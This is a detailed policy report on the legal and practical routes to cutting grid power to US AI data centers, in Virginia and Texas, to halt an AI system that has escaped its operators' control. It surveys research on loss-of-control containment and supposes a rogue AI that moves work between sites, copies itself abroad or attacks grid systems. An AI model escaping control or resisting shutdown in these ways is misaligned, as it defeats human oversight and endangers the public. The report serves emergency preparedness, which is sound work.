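# Who can order the power cut: divided control of US electricity and a coordinated shutdown of AI data centers

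## How electricity reaches a data center and who can order it cut

Large AI systems run in data centers, buildings full of specialized chips that need constant electricity. The largest sites draw as much power as a city. Because the chips stop without electricity, some researchers who plan for AI emergencies list a power cut among the last resorts against a system that its operators can no longer control. Such a system might run at several sites at once. Stopping it this way would require a multi-site halt, which means cutting grid power to several AI data centers at about the same time.

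No single body controls all the electricity that reaches US data centers. Private companies, cities, customer-owned cooperatives and the federal government all sell power. State and federal agencies share responsibility for regulating electricity under a 1935 statute, and non-profit organizations run much of the high-voltage grid without owning it. Who could lawfully order a cut therefore depends on where a data center is and who supplies it.

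### From the power plant to the chip

A kilowatt-hour, the energy a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour, might start at a gas-fired power plant. State authorities decided whether and where the plant's owner could build it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the federal regulator of electricity, repeated in a June 18, 2026 news release that selecting, siting and permitting power plants remains a matter for the states.

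The owner now sells the kilowatt-hour to a utility, which will resell it to customers. A sale for resale is a wholesale sale, so authority passes to FERC. Wholesale prices must be "just and reasonable". *The President and the Power Grid*, a 2026 essay published by the Michigan Law Review, recounts the origin of that standard in 1935. High-voltage transmission lines carry the power across the region. FERC regulates the charges and conditions for using those lines and reviews the reliability standards that a separate body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes for them.

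At a substation, transformers lower the voltage and the electricity enters the local utility's system. A very large campus often has its own substation and takes power at or near transmission voltage, bypassing the neighborhood wires. In both cases, the utility is selling to a final user, so the sale is legally a retail sale, which states regulate. For a private utility, a state commission sets the rates and terms of service, including the conditions for disconnecting a customer.

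The last boundary is the point of interconnection, where the grid ends and the customer's own equipment begins. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the energy losses beyond that point as 2–3 percent in the campus distribution equipment, 2–4 percent in the uninterruptible power supply (a battery-backed unit that bridges short interruptions), 4–6 percent in the server racks' power supplies, and 8–12 percent in the voltage regulators on the circuit boards. Together, these losses leave between 0.77 and 0.85 of each kilowatt-hour delivered to the campus for the chips, not counting the energy used for cooling. The data center's operator controls everything on this side of the boundary, including standby generators that can keep the chips running after the utility has opened its switch.

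Cutting power to a region's data centers would require operating many switches. In July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia led data centers to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid within moments. That load was spread across 25 to 30 substations and about 60 separate load points, according to Mughees and colleagues. A utility ordered to cut the same demand on purpose would have to disconnect roughly as many points in just one corridor of one state.

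### The line that Congress drew in 1935

In 1927 the Supreme Court limited states' power to regulate electricity sales across their borders, which left a gap in regulation as utilities were growing larger and more interconnected. Congress filled the gap with the Federal Power Act of 1935, which divided authority between the federal government and the states. The act gave the Federal Power Commission, which had previously regulated non-federal hydroelectric dams, authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales. States kept authority over retail sales and over the siting and permitting of plants and lines. They also kept any authority that Congress did not expressly give the commission, and JD Supra's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* restates this default rule for data centers.

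In 1977 Congress split the work of the Federal Power Commission between FERC, which took over grid regulation and rates, and the new Department of Energy, which took over other functions. Congress designed FERC to resist presidential direction. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three can come from one party. The Secretary of Energy answers to the President and holds the emergency powers in section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act.

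The jurisdictional line drawn in 1935 divides electricity transactions by whether they are wholesale or retail and interstate or local, regardless of how the customer uses the power. That worked reasonably well when retail customers were homes, shops and factories. But a data center that needs a gigawatt directly from the transmission grid doesn't fit neatly on either side, and federal and state governments have been arguing since late 2025 about which side it belongs on.

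On October 23, 2025, the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider federal rules for connecting "large loads" to the interstate transmission system. FERC describes a large load as demand above 20 megawatts. According to the law firm White & Case, the Department acknowledged that FERC had historically avoided jurisdiction over such connections, but argued that they are a critical component of open access to transmission. The Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* reports that Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman, advised against using federal jurisdiction this way. The public comments ran to more than 3,500 pages.

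FERC's answer, in June 2026, was narrower than the Department's argument. It ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or change their rules for large loads. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026), FERC used these orders to claim exclusive jurisdiction over interstate transmission service "to eligible customers on behalf of large loads". The eligible customer is normally the utility or other supplier that books transmission for the data center, so federal authority covers that booking but not the retail contract between supplier and data center. FERC left the states to decide the specific terms of retail sales to large loads, which companies may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the large-load project itself.

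Some developers try to shorten the path by building beside a power plant. The arrangement does not escape the division. In an order on such sites in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., FERC claimed authority over the generator's connection to the interstate grid and over any interstate transmission that the data center uses. It also affirmed that states have "exclusive authority" over retail terms, the siting of generators, the generation mix and transmission within a single state, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. (Transmission within a single state is a small category almost everywhere except Texas, most of which has its own grid and falls outside most federal regulation.)

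None of this settles who picks the customer to disconnect, though a FERC ruling on October 9, 2026 came much closer. PJM expects power to run short from 2027, mostly because of new data centers, and had proposed that large new customers either line up matching new generation or accept losing power first in an emergency. FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that the curtailment rules intrude on state jurisdiction and may be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). PJM therefore cannot single out new data centers for disconnection ahead of homes, hospitals or schools, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*; state officials decide who loses power first. FERC commissioner David Rosner thinks data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers,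 but he too wants state regulators to write the "clear rules for which customers should be curtailed first".

One part of the plan survived. Since October 12, 2026, utilities have had to report to a PJM registry any customer that uses very large amounts of electricity at a single site. PJM will know where these sites are but not what software runs there, and it still has no right to choose among them.

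FERC was ruling on a grid operator's plan for a shortage of generation and was not asked about an AI system out of control, so the ruling has limited bearing here. It still points to a problem with justifying a cut. FERC defines curtailment as a temporary reduction in production or use that helps to balance supply and demand and relieves stress on the grid. A dangerous AI system in a data center on a well-supplied grid would not cause that stress, so it would not trigger the ordinary procedures for cutting off large customers.

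### Owners, regulators and grid operators

A utility, a regulator and a grid operator each have a different kind of control over the power line to a data center. The utility owns the line and employs the people who can open the switch. It also has a contract with the data center and, usually, a legal duty to serve it.

FERC and the state commissions regulate prices and conditions but do not operate the grid themselves. They act mostly through written proceedings in which the affected companies can reply. FERC regarded its June 2026 orders as urgent, yet they gave the grid operators 60 days to answer and let them ask for a suspension of up to 90 days. That pace suits writing rules for control rooms to apply later, but it is too slow for stopping a particular machine on a particular afternoon. A regulator could do that only with a separate emergency power.

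Grid operators balance supply and demand from minute to minute. When supply falls dangerously short, they order load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to keep the grid from collapsing. Such an order typically specifies an amount in megawatts, and the utilities choose which circuits to disconnect. The six operators under FERC are PJM, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) and the operators for California, New England and New York. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) does the same work for most of Texas, and in much of the Southeast and the West the utilities run the grid themselves. Rules for large customers differ from one operator to the next. All six operators under FERC have now filed proposals in response to the June orders. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds no single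 national approach in the proposals, which differ on cost, curtailment and whether a project must bring its own power.

The owners are more varied still. In round figures, the four kinds of utility look like this:

| Kind of utility | Owner | Who sets its retail terms | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned utility | Private shareholders | The state commission | Fewer than 200 companies, about seven in ten customers |
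| Municipal utility or public utility district | A city or local district | The city council or a local board | About 2,000 utilities, about one customer in seven |
| Electric cooperative | Its own customers | A board that the customers elect, in most states | Between 800 and 900 utilities, about one customer in eight |
| Federal supplier | The US government | The supplier's own board or administrator | A handful, selling mostly to other utilities |

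Most American utilities are small local bodies that largely govern themselves and mostly fall outside FERC's control of rates. Investor-owned companies serve most customers, however, and for them the state commission is the first authority to consider. A halt confined to investor-owned utilities in two or three states would involve few authorities. Including a campus served by a cooperative would add the cooperative's board, which answers to its own members.

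### Where the idea of a power cut comes from

The literature on stopping AI systems by cutting their power is new, and most of it comes from people who study AI, not electricity. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) catalogued technical means governments could use to halt dangerous AI development. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that studies the risks of advanced AI. Most of the catalogue covers slower measures, such as tracking chips and monitoring data centers. A one-page appendix on emergencies lists shutting down parts of the electrical grid among "last-resort" measures for further research, along with electromagnetic-pulse weapons and pervasive cyber weapons.

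Barnett and colleagues consider it "relatively technically straightforward" to shut down a system confined to data centers. They consider a grid shutdown for the worse case, in which the system has spread to personal computers and other ordinary devices, and say it is unclear whether any method would work. The grid shutdown would black out a region, including homes, while a multi-site halt would be much smaller and target particular customers. In the appendix, they refer to "authorities" and "governments" but do not specify which authority would give the order in either case.

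Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gave power a more definite place. He treats containment as an attack on whatever an AI system needs in order to keep operating, and he lists five such dependencies: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. His containment measures come in three classes:

- Class 0 stays within a single facility.
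- Class 1 includes shutting down particular computing clusters or cloud regions and severing networks.
- Class 2 is the widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, power included. Lost medical, food and water supplies could affect billions of people, so he would reserve it for the imminent loss of human control over the future.

A multi-site halt belongs partly to each class. Its targets fall under Class 1 and its method, cutting power, under Class 2, although a cut at the data centers' own substations would spare the hospitals and waterworks whose loss of power makes Class 2 so terrible. Such halts may rarely be needed. Gruetzemacher expects the jump from one data center to something larger to be abrupt, and thinks it unlikely that an incident would ever require action at only two or three. If he is right, halting a handful of campuses would be either more than the incident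 requires or far too little.

For Class 2, he wants "the highest level of political authorization" and very confident verification of the threat, but he doesn't say which office should decide. In a footnote he considers what should happen if nobody can reach the people in charge of infrastructure controls, and suggests that there may need to be protocols that default to a shutdown. In US electricity, much of the problem is identifying those people.

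*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation across AI companies' published safety frameworks. Its main recommendations are that developers set and rehearse escalation protocols and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures, and that governments track computing resources, consider mandatory incident reporting and coordinate across sectors and borders. These recommendations don't give anyone the authority to order a shutdown.

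US law became the subject only in October 2026, when the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University released a white paper for discussion, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*. In it, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They consider the case for a cut strongest when the system is moderately dangerous and someone has identified the hardware it runs on. Even then, they argue, if the companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court, and a cut from the grid is "at best a weak backstop". They list five ways a shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the machines, on-site backup power, and unsettled questions about the law and which institutions are responsible.

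This contradicts Barnett and colleagues less than it first appears to. Shutting down a known data center may well be simple for an engineer who has access and permission, and much of the Brown argument is about how an official would get either. Colgan and colleagues also complain that existing policy proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The technical papers have a different weakness, since they also leave open who should decide.

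The energy bill that the US Senate was due to debate in November 2026 addresses other worries. According to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*, it would speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, make large data centers pay more of the cost of grid upgrades, and protect other customers from paying for projects that fail. More bills on AI and data centers are likely in 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses.

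### Five questions for any power cut

Whether the Brown conclusion holds in a given place depends on local details. The answers to the same five questions could be quite different for a state-regulated company in Virginia, a city-owned utility and a federal power agency.

1. Who may order a cut? Somebody in a utility's control room can nearly always open the switch. The question is whose instruction makes it lawful to do so, and whether that person or body may act alone or needs a vote, a hearing or a request from someone else.
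2. On what ground? Laws that permit disconnection name their occasions: a shortage of power, a safety hazard, an unpaid bill, a war. An official who believes that an AI system is dangerous has to fit that belief into one of them or find a law that covers it directly.
3. Whom does the order bind? An instruction to a utility does not by itself oblige the data center to leave its generators off. Nor does a state commission's order reach a supplier across the state line.
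4. How fast does it work? There is the time to issue the order and the time to carry it out, and the first can be far longer. For a multi-site halt the slowest site sets the pace, because a system that can move its work elsewhere needs only one place to be late.
5. How can someone challenge it? The owner of a data center stands to lose a great deal of money for every hour without power and will have lawyers. Some orders take effect at once and leave the argument for later. Others a judge can suspend before anyone touches a switch, and in an emergency that lasts only hours, a suspension of a day decides the matter.

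## Virginia: investor-owned utilities under a state commission

Northern Virginia has the largest cluster of data centers in the world. In 2024 the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, the research arm of the Virginia legislature, put the region's share of reported data-center capacity at 13 percent worldwide and 25 percent in the Americas. The non-profit Electric Power Research Institute estimated that data centers used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023. Most of the state's data centers buy their electricity from Dominion Energy, a shareholder-owned company whose legal name in Virginia is Virginia Electric and Power Company. Electric cooperatives serve some large campuses.

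The State Corporation Commission, made up of three judges elected by the legislature, regulates Dominion, so an official who wanted to halt AI systems in Northern Virginia might well call the commission first. The commission has a great deal of power over Dominion but very little over the data centers and other customers that Dominion serves.

### What the commission controls

The Code of Virginia's *Services, Rates, Charges, Etc* article requires a public utility to furnish "reasonably adequate service and facilities" at reasonable rates to anyone along its lines who wants them. Dominion owes this duty to data centers as it does to other customers, and there is no exception for customers who do something dangerous with the electricity.

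The commission enforces that duty to serve and sets the price of electricity. Dominion must keep its rates and terms of service on file with the commission, which can change them. Under the Code of Virginia, if the commission investigates a complaint and finds a utility's practice unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory, it can substitute a practice of its own. It could perhaps use this power to add a new ground for disconnection to Dominion's terms, such as a finding by a named agency that an AI system on the premises is out of its operator's control. That would be hard to reconcile with the duty to serve, and an act of the legislature would be much more likely to survive a court challenge.

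Either way, someone would have to make the change well before the emergency. A utility must normally give the commission and the public 30 days' notice of a change in its filed rates or rules, though the commission can allow less. For an investor-owned electric company, the commission suspends the proposed change while it investigates, and has up to nine months from the filing to decide. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) closed one such case on November 25, 2025. Dominion's application had asked for $822 million more revenue in 2026 and a further $345 million in 2027, along with changes to its terms of service.

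Even minor requests take months. On June 25, 2024, Dominion applied to offer an optional, experimental rate for carbon-free electricity. The Virginia State Corporation Commission issued its *Order for Notice and Hearing* (2024) on July 22, and the rate became available on February 1, 2025.

The commission has urgent powers, but most concern money. If a utility is earning too much and a full hearing would take more than 90 days, the commission may temporarily reduce the utility's rates after giving it ten days' notice and a chance to present evidence. The commission may also temporarily raise rates when a utility shows that it faces an emergency. Either order can last nine months and may be extended by three.

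The commission's emergency power comes closer to allowing a power cut. The section of state law reprinted in FindLaw's *Commission may authorize action by public utility in time of emergency* (2025) applies when a utility cannot meet all its customers' usual needs because of strikes, accidents, lack of fuel "or for any other reason". The commission may then authorize the utility to take steps that limit the harm to public health and safety. The section sets no notice period, so the commission could presumably act within hours. A rogue AI system would not trigger the section while Dominion had enough electricity for all its customers, because "any other reason" refers to the causes of a shortage.

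The same section lets the commission require curtailment plans, which set out how a utility will reduce service in a shortage. These plans matter more now that FERC's October ruling on PJM has left states to decide the order in which customers are disconnected. Virginia's commission could require Dominion's plan to disconnect new data centers first, but the plan would still apply only in a shortage.

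The commission can also issue injunctions, as a court can, to enforce the laws it administers. Those laws cover utilities, banks, insurers and securities, and none deals with what a utility customer's software does. Anyone who objects to a commission order on utility service or rates can appeal directly to the Supreme Court of Virginia, which may suspend all or part of the order while it considers the case.

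### When Dominion may cut off a customer

Since the commission has no evident power to order a cut for this purpose, the next place to look is Dominion's contract with its customers. Dominion Energy (2025) had terms of service on file in August 2025, before the commission finished its latest review, that allowed the company to cut off or interrupt a customer on these grounds:

| Ground | Notice to the customer |
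|---|---|
| Suspected theft of electricity or tampering with the meter | None |
| Unsafe wiring or equipment, or use that may harm Dominion's facilities or other customers' service | None |
| Unpaid bill, breach of the terms, suspected fraud or refusal of access to the meter | Ten days |
| Request from a public authority having jurisdiction | None stated |
| Shortage of power or disturbance on the grid | None |
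| Riot, war, fire or a similar condition near Dominion's equipment | None |
| Construction or maintenance | None |

For most of these grounds, Dominion "reserves the right" to act or "may" act, but it "will discontinue" service "whenever requested by any public authority having jurisdiction". The authority only has to make a request, and Dominion will not reconnect the customer until the same authority agrees. This clause would be very convenient for anyone planning a halt, because nobody at Dominion would have to form an opinion about AI.

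The clause obliges Dominion to obey an authority that has jurisdiction, but it does not give any authority jurisdiction. A building inspector may have jurisdiction over dangerous wiring, and a judge has it over the parties to a lawsuit, but no state or federal agency has an obvious statutory power to close a data center because of what its software is doing. Dominion's lawyers would want to see the legal basis for an order before the company cut power, since an unlawful cut would breach its duty to serve. This supports the view of Colgan and colleagues that officials facing uncooperative companies would have to go to court, since a judge's order would most clearly satisfy the clause.

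State law may also delay a shutdown, because it forbids an electric utility to terminate a customer's service without ten days' notice by mail. The same section exempts utilities "acting upon orders from an authority having jurisdiction", but only from a special procedure for residential customers suspected of tampering with their meters. A data center could therefore argue that Dominion must wait ten days even under a proper order. Dominion could reply that a temporary interruption is not a termination. It could also cite a different clause in its terms, which lets it shut down its own equipment in an area without notice when a public authority orders it to. But under that clause Dominion must restore power promptly once it believes it can do so safely, so the authority would lose its veto over reconnection.

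The other grounds fit poorly when the danger comes from the customer's computers. Dominion may act at once if a customer's equipment is unsafe or unsuitable for receiving electricity, but an AI system can be dangerous even when the electrical equipment is safe. Dominion may also act if the customer's use of electricity interferes with its facilities or with service to others. That could cover an AI system that caused violent swings in a campus's demand, and perhaps one that attacked Dominion's control room. It would not cover a system that was stealing money, breaking into hospitals' computers or copying itself abroad.

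Anyone improvising a shutdown would be most tempted to use the clause on riots, war and fire. It also covers any "other condition" near Dominion's live equipment that is beyond the company's reasonable control, if the company believes in good faith that it must cut power to protect the public. A court would probably read "other condition" to mean a physical danger near the lines, like the others the clause lists, although a bold lawyer might argue that it includes a runaway AI system in a building next to a Dominion substation. Dominion would also have to decide for itself to cut off a customer worth a great deal of money to it.

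The customer bears nearly all the loss from a cut. Dominion disclaims liability for any damages, direct or indirect, when it discontinues service under its terms. If it does so because the customer breached the agreement, the customer also owes the minimum monthly charge for the rest of the contract. A data center could try to recover its losses from whichever authority requested the cut, but the terms bar the simplest claim, which would be against Dominion. Dominion charges non-residential customers $25.15 to reconnect.

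Dominion's terms allow a data center to start its diesel generators after its grid power is cut. They generally forbid a customer to run another source of electricity alongside the grid without the company's consent, but they make an exception for periods when Dominion's supply fails or is interrupted. An authority that wants to stop the chips therefore needs a second order, addressed to the data center.

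### The governor's emergency powers

A governor can usually act by signing an order. The National Governors Association's *Executive Authority During Energy Emergencies* (2021) counted at least 14 states where the governor can declare an energy emergency separately from other kinds of emergency. The association defines an energy emergency as an actual or imminent interruption of energy supply that is severe enough to threaten people's health and safety.

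Under the *Electric energy emergencies* section of the Code of Virginia, an emergency requires an unplanned interruption of generation or transmission caused by a crime affecting either one, an act of war, terrorism, or a natural event such as a hurricane. The governor must also find that the responsible federal and state agencies and reliability councils cannot cope with it. A declaration takes effect as soon as the governor files it, lasts up to 30 days and is renewable, though the legislature can end it by joint resolution. The attorney general can ask a Richmond court for a temporary order enforcing the declaration, and the court may grant one without first notifying the other side.

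That is fast, but the main powers it unlocks are all for producing more electricity. The governor can require idle power plants to run and sell their output to the state, which must pay for it, and can ask the Secretary of Energy to use section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. If an AI system sabotaged a power station, the governor could declare an emergency under this law, but the law does not expressly allow the governor to switch off the data center running that system.

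The Code of Virginia's *Emergency Services and Disaster Law* is more promising. It lets the governor declare a state of emergency over a threatened or actual disaster, and its definition of disaster includes "cyber incidents". The law defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that jeopardizes computers, information, or infrastructure that computers control. An AI system that was breaking into other people's machines would easily fit that definition. One that was helping someone design a pathogen would have to qualify another way, perhaps under the law's wider definition of an emergency, which includes threats of substantial harm to the population.

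During an emergency the governor may "control, restrict, allocate or regulate" the use and distribution of food, fuel, clothing and other commodities, goods, services and resources. The list does not mention electricity. Electricity could easily be considered a commodity or a service, but it is about as easy to argue that the power covers only measures "under any state or federal emergency services programs" and that legislators were thinking of rationing after a hurricane. The governor's authority may be clearer over standby generators than over the grid supply, because the generators burn diesel or gas and the law lists fuel. An order under this law could address both Dominion and the data center, which no clause in Dominion's terms can do.

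Such an order has the force of law if the governor so declares, and it lapses after 45 days unless the legislature acts. A violation is a Class 1 misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $2,500. The fine is too small to deter the owner of an AI campus, but the jail term might deter its managers. Public and private agencies that comply with an emergency order are generally immune from claims for resulting damage, which would give Dominion some further protection.

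Counties have a local version of the same power, but only over resource systems that lie entirely within their borders and do not affect their neighbors. The high-voltage network around a large campus is unlikely to qualify.

The 2014 edition of Virginia's code also contains an old wartime provision, reproduced in Justia's *Authorization of precautions* (2014). It lets the governor order blackouts as a precaution against air raids, but only when the United States is at war with a foreign country and the governor thinks Virginia is in grave peril.

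So the disaster law offers the best legal basis for a governor's order, though not a clear one. A governor convinced of the danger could sign the order and Dominion could comply the same day. The data center's lawyers would meanwhile ask a judge to rule that the legislature never gave the governor control of individual customers' electricity, and both sides would have reasonable arguments.

### Whether Washington could direct the commission

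Under a line of Supreme Court cases that began with one about electricity, the federal government cannot order every state commission to cut off the data centers in its territory. Such an order would have let someone facing AI systems in several states avoid repeating this process in each one.

*FERC v. Mississippi* (1982) concerned the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which Congress passed during the energy crises of the 1970s. The act required state commissions to consider a list of federal proposals on rates and service, such as charging different prices at different times of day. The commissions had to hold hearings on the proposals but could reject all of them. They also had to carry out FERC's rules favoring small power producers, which they could do by settling disputes between those producers and utilities. Mississippi and its commission sued, arguing that Congress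 had no right to assign work to a state agency.

Five justices upheld the whole act. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that Congress could have taken over the regulation of private utilities completely, so it could take the milder step of letting the states continue to regulate them on condition that they consider the federal proposals. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected that the act would "conscript state utility commissions into the national bureaucratic army".

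Her view of conscription largely prevailed in *Printz v. United States* (1997). A federal gun law required local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of people buying handguns until a national system was ready. Two sheriffs, from Montana and Arizona, refused and sued. The court ruled for them by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress may not command state officers to administer or enforce a federal regulatory program, however small the task. He said the Mississippi case was different because commissions there had only to consider federal standards, as a condition of continuing to regulate a field that Congress could have taken over.

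In his dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens warned that a terrorist threat or an epidemic might require local officials to act before federal personnel could arrive. The majority made no exception for such emergencies and refused to weigh the benefits of a federal command against its intrusion on the states. A federal order to Virginia's commission or governor to disconnect an AI campus would therefore probably be invalid, however grave the danger.

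Congress has two ways around this. The first is to ask commissions to consider a model rule on AI emergencies, as it did in 2021 with standards for demand response and electric-vehicle charging. Commissions had two years to finish considering those standards and were free to decline them. A model rule might help with preparation, but fifty commissions would probably produce many different versions.

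The far more powerful method is to bypass the commission and order Dominion directly. *Printz* protects state governments, and Dominion is a private company, so Congress could authorize a federal agency to order it to disconnect a named customer. A valid federal order would override any conflicting state rule and satisfy Dominion's own terms, which refer to "any" public authority having jurisdiction. The Department of Energy's 2026 emergency orders, which allow PJM to move data centers to backup power, likewise work through a grid operator rather than state commissions. Virginia's constitutional protection therefore matters less than it first seems, but the federal government does need a statute that covers this danger.

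A state can help voluntarily. Virginia's disaster law makes it state policy to coordinate with the federal government and lets the governor provide for the enforcement of national emergency programs. The governor could turn a federal request into a state order on the same day, but could also ignore it.

### Why a say over connections is not a power to disconnect

Federal officials have spent the past year trying to gain more influence over data centers' electricity, but through rules for connecting to the grid rather than through such a statute. In October 2025, the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider rules for connecting large loads and asked it to finish by the end of April 2026. He proposed, among other things, a faster connection for customers who agree to let the grid operator reduce their supply when it needs to.

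State regulators objected, and the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents them, argued to FERC that connecting a retail customer is part of retail service and so a matter for the states. FERC gave them much of what they wanted. Its December 2025 order on data centers beside power plants and its June 2026 orders to the grid operators both left retail terms to the states.

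If FERC had claimed all the authority the Department wanted, it would have gained control over the conditions on which a utility or a data center may book and use the transmission system. Even if it then withdrew a booking, electricity would continue to flow to the campus until somebody at the utility opened a breaker. The utility's retail contract and its duty to serve would both require it to keep that breaker closed.

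A recent change in Virginia law has the same limit. From July 1, 2027, electricity distributors in the state may delay service to a customer, despite their duty to serve, if they must do so to keep the grid reliable, stay within available capacity, or comply with connection rules from the state commission or FERC. The change gives Dominion a new reason to keep a data center waiting, but not to cut off one that is already running.

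Connection rules could still help if they included the right condition. In its December order, FERC told PJM to offer "non-firm" transmission service, under which a customer can connect sooner by accepting that PJM may interrupt it when the grid is under strain. Virginia's commission might similarly approve terms for new AI campuses that allow disconnection when a specified official finds danger, and require the generators to stay off. The customer's advance agreement would remove most of the argument about jurisdiction. The campuses already operating in Northern Virginia have not agreed to such terms, and changing their terms would take the commission up to nine months.

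## Texas: a grid outside most federal regulation

Most of Texas has its own grid, which ERCOT runs under state supervision. FERC does not set wholesale prices or the terms for using transmission lines there. In June 2026, the same week FERC sent its large-load orders to the six grid operators it regulates, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved ERCOT's own process for connecting customers of 75 megawatts or more, Utility Dive reported. An official planning a halt in Virginia has to deal with a state commission, FERC and a grid operator that FERC regulates, while in most of Texas the state oversees both the utilities and the grid operator.

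The state has recently used that control on data centers twice. A 2025 law lets utilities cut off some of them during a power shortage, and in August 2026 the governor stopped new ones from connecting to the grid.

### Why FERC's authority stops at the Texas grid

FERC's general authority extends only to interstate commerce. Electricity is in interstate commerce if it leaves one state and is used in another. This test covers nearly every utility on a grid that spans several states, because power from many plants mixes on the same lines. In 1972 the Supreme Court applied it to Florida Power & Light, which had no lines crossing the state border. The company's power mixed with that of a neighboring utility that sent power to Georgia, and the court accepted this as enough for federal jurisdiction.

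Texas utilities avoid this result by keeping their grid electrically separate. ERCOT's alternating current is not synchronized with the eastern or western grid. A few converter stations pass limited amounts of power to and from the eastern grid and Mexico as direct current. The utilities have guarded this separation. One night in May 1976, a West Texas power company whose parent wanted an interstate connection sent power into Oklahoma for a few hours. The utilities serving Dallas and Houston promptly cut their links with the company.

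The dispute ended when FERC ordered some of the direct-current ties under provisions Congress had added in 1978. These provisions let FERC order a connection or transmission service without bringing the companies under its general authority. They still apply in Texas, but they are for making connections, so they would not help anyone trying to break one.

Two other federal powers apply to the Texas grid. FERC enforces national reliability standards there, which require operators to be able to shed load in an emergency but do not give them a reason to cut off a particular customer. The Secretary of Energy can also issue emergency orders to ERCOT under section 202(c), and did so during the February 2021 storm.

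About 50 Texas counties are outside the ERCOT region, in areas including El Paso, parts of the Panhandle and far East Texas, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). El Paso is on the western grid, and SPP and MISO operate the grid in most of the other areas. FERC regulates transmission and wholesale sales in those counties, as it does in Virginia. An instruction to ERCOT would not affect a data center campus there.

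### How the state divides control

The legislature writes the Texas Utilities Code, and the Public Utility Commission makes rules under it. The governor appoints the commission's five members with the state senate's consent. The commission has complete authority over the finances, budget and operations of ERCOT, a non-profit corporation. ERCOT writes detailed technical rules, which need the commission's approval.

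ERCOT's ordinary rulemaking is slow. Its new connection process took more than 200 hours of live discussion, according to the American Public Power Association, and passed through two subcommittees, an advisory committee and ERCOT's board before it reached the commission. But in a shortage, ERCOT's control room operators can order utilities to shed load within minutes, without a vote.

In most of the ERCOT region, competing retailers sell electricity to data centers, while a regulated transmission and distribution utility owns the wires, delivers the power and operates the switches. An order to cut power would therefore have to go to that utility. Cooperatives and city utilities usually both sell and deliver power.

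A data center would find it hard to sue ERCOT for its losses. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects state agencies from lawsuits, and that complaints about ERCOT belong before the commission.

### What Senate Bill 6 allows

ERCOT estimated that demand, which peaked at 86 gigawatts in 2024, would grow by 130 to 150 gigawatts by 2030, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The legislature responded with Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on June 20, 2025, and which took effect immediately (Balch & Bingham, *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules for Large Energy Loads in ERCOT*, 2025). According to a committee analysis for the Texas Legislature, the bill would protect households from outages by making large customers share the burden of load shedding.

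Press coverage often called the bill a "kill switch" for data centers. The enrolled text, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, is much narrower. It provides three main ways to reduce a large customer's demand:

| | Compulsory load shedding | Backup power or curtailment | Paid reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Customers supplied at transmission voltage and connected after December 31, 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, with backup generators that can serve at least half their demand | Customers of at least 75 megawatts that volunteer |
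| Occasion | ERCOT orders firm load shed | ERCOT has used all available market services except those that steady the grid's frequency | ERCOT expects an emergency |
| Notice | None stated, but the utility must confer with the customer where feasible | Reasonable notice | At least 24 hours |
| Who acts | The local utility | The customer, when the utility passes on ERCOT's direction | The customer, in return for payment |

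Compulsory load shedding is closest to the press description. "Firm load" means customers who have not agreed to interruptions. The local utility must have a protocol for curtailing each covered customer and must install any necessary equipment before that customer connects. ERCOT must make sure the protocols exist, but the act does not give it its own switch.

This provision does not include the 75-megawatt threshold. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* interprets it as covering all non-critical loads that take power at transmission voltage and were connected after the end of 2025. The requirement does not apply to data centers connected earlier, whatever their size, but their utilities can still include them in ordinary load shedding.

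The equipment could be very useful in a halt. Unlike a utility facing the dozens of load points in Northern Virginia, a Texas utility should have a prepared way to disconnect each new campus without blacking out its neighbors. But the provision covers curtailment only "during firm load shed". An ERCOT operator who declared a shortage on a well-supplied grid to cut off one data center would be misusing that authority, and the data center's lawyers could prove it from ERCOT's records.

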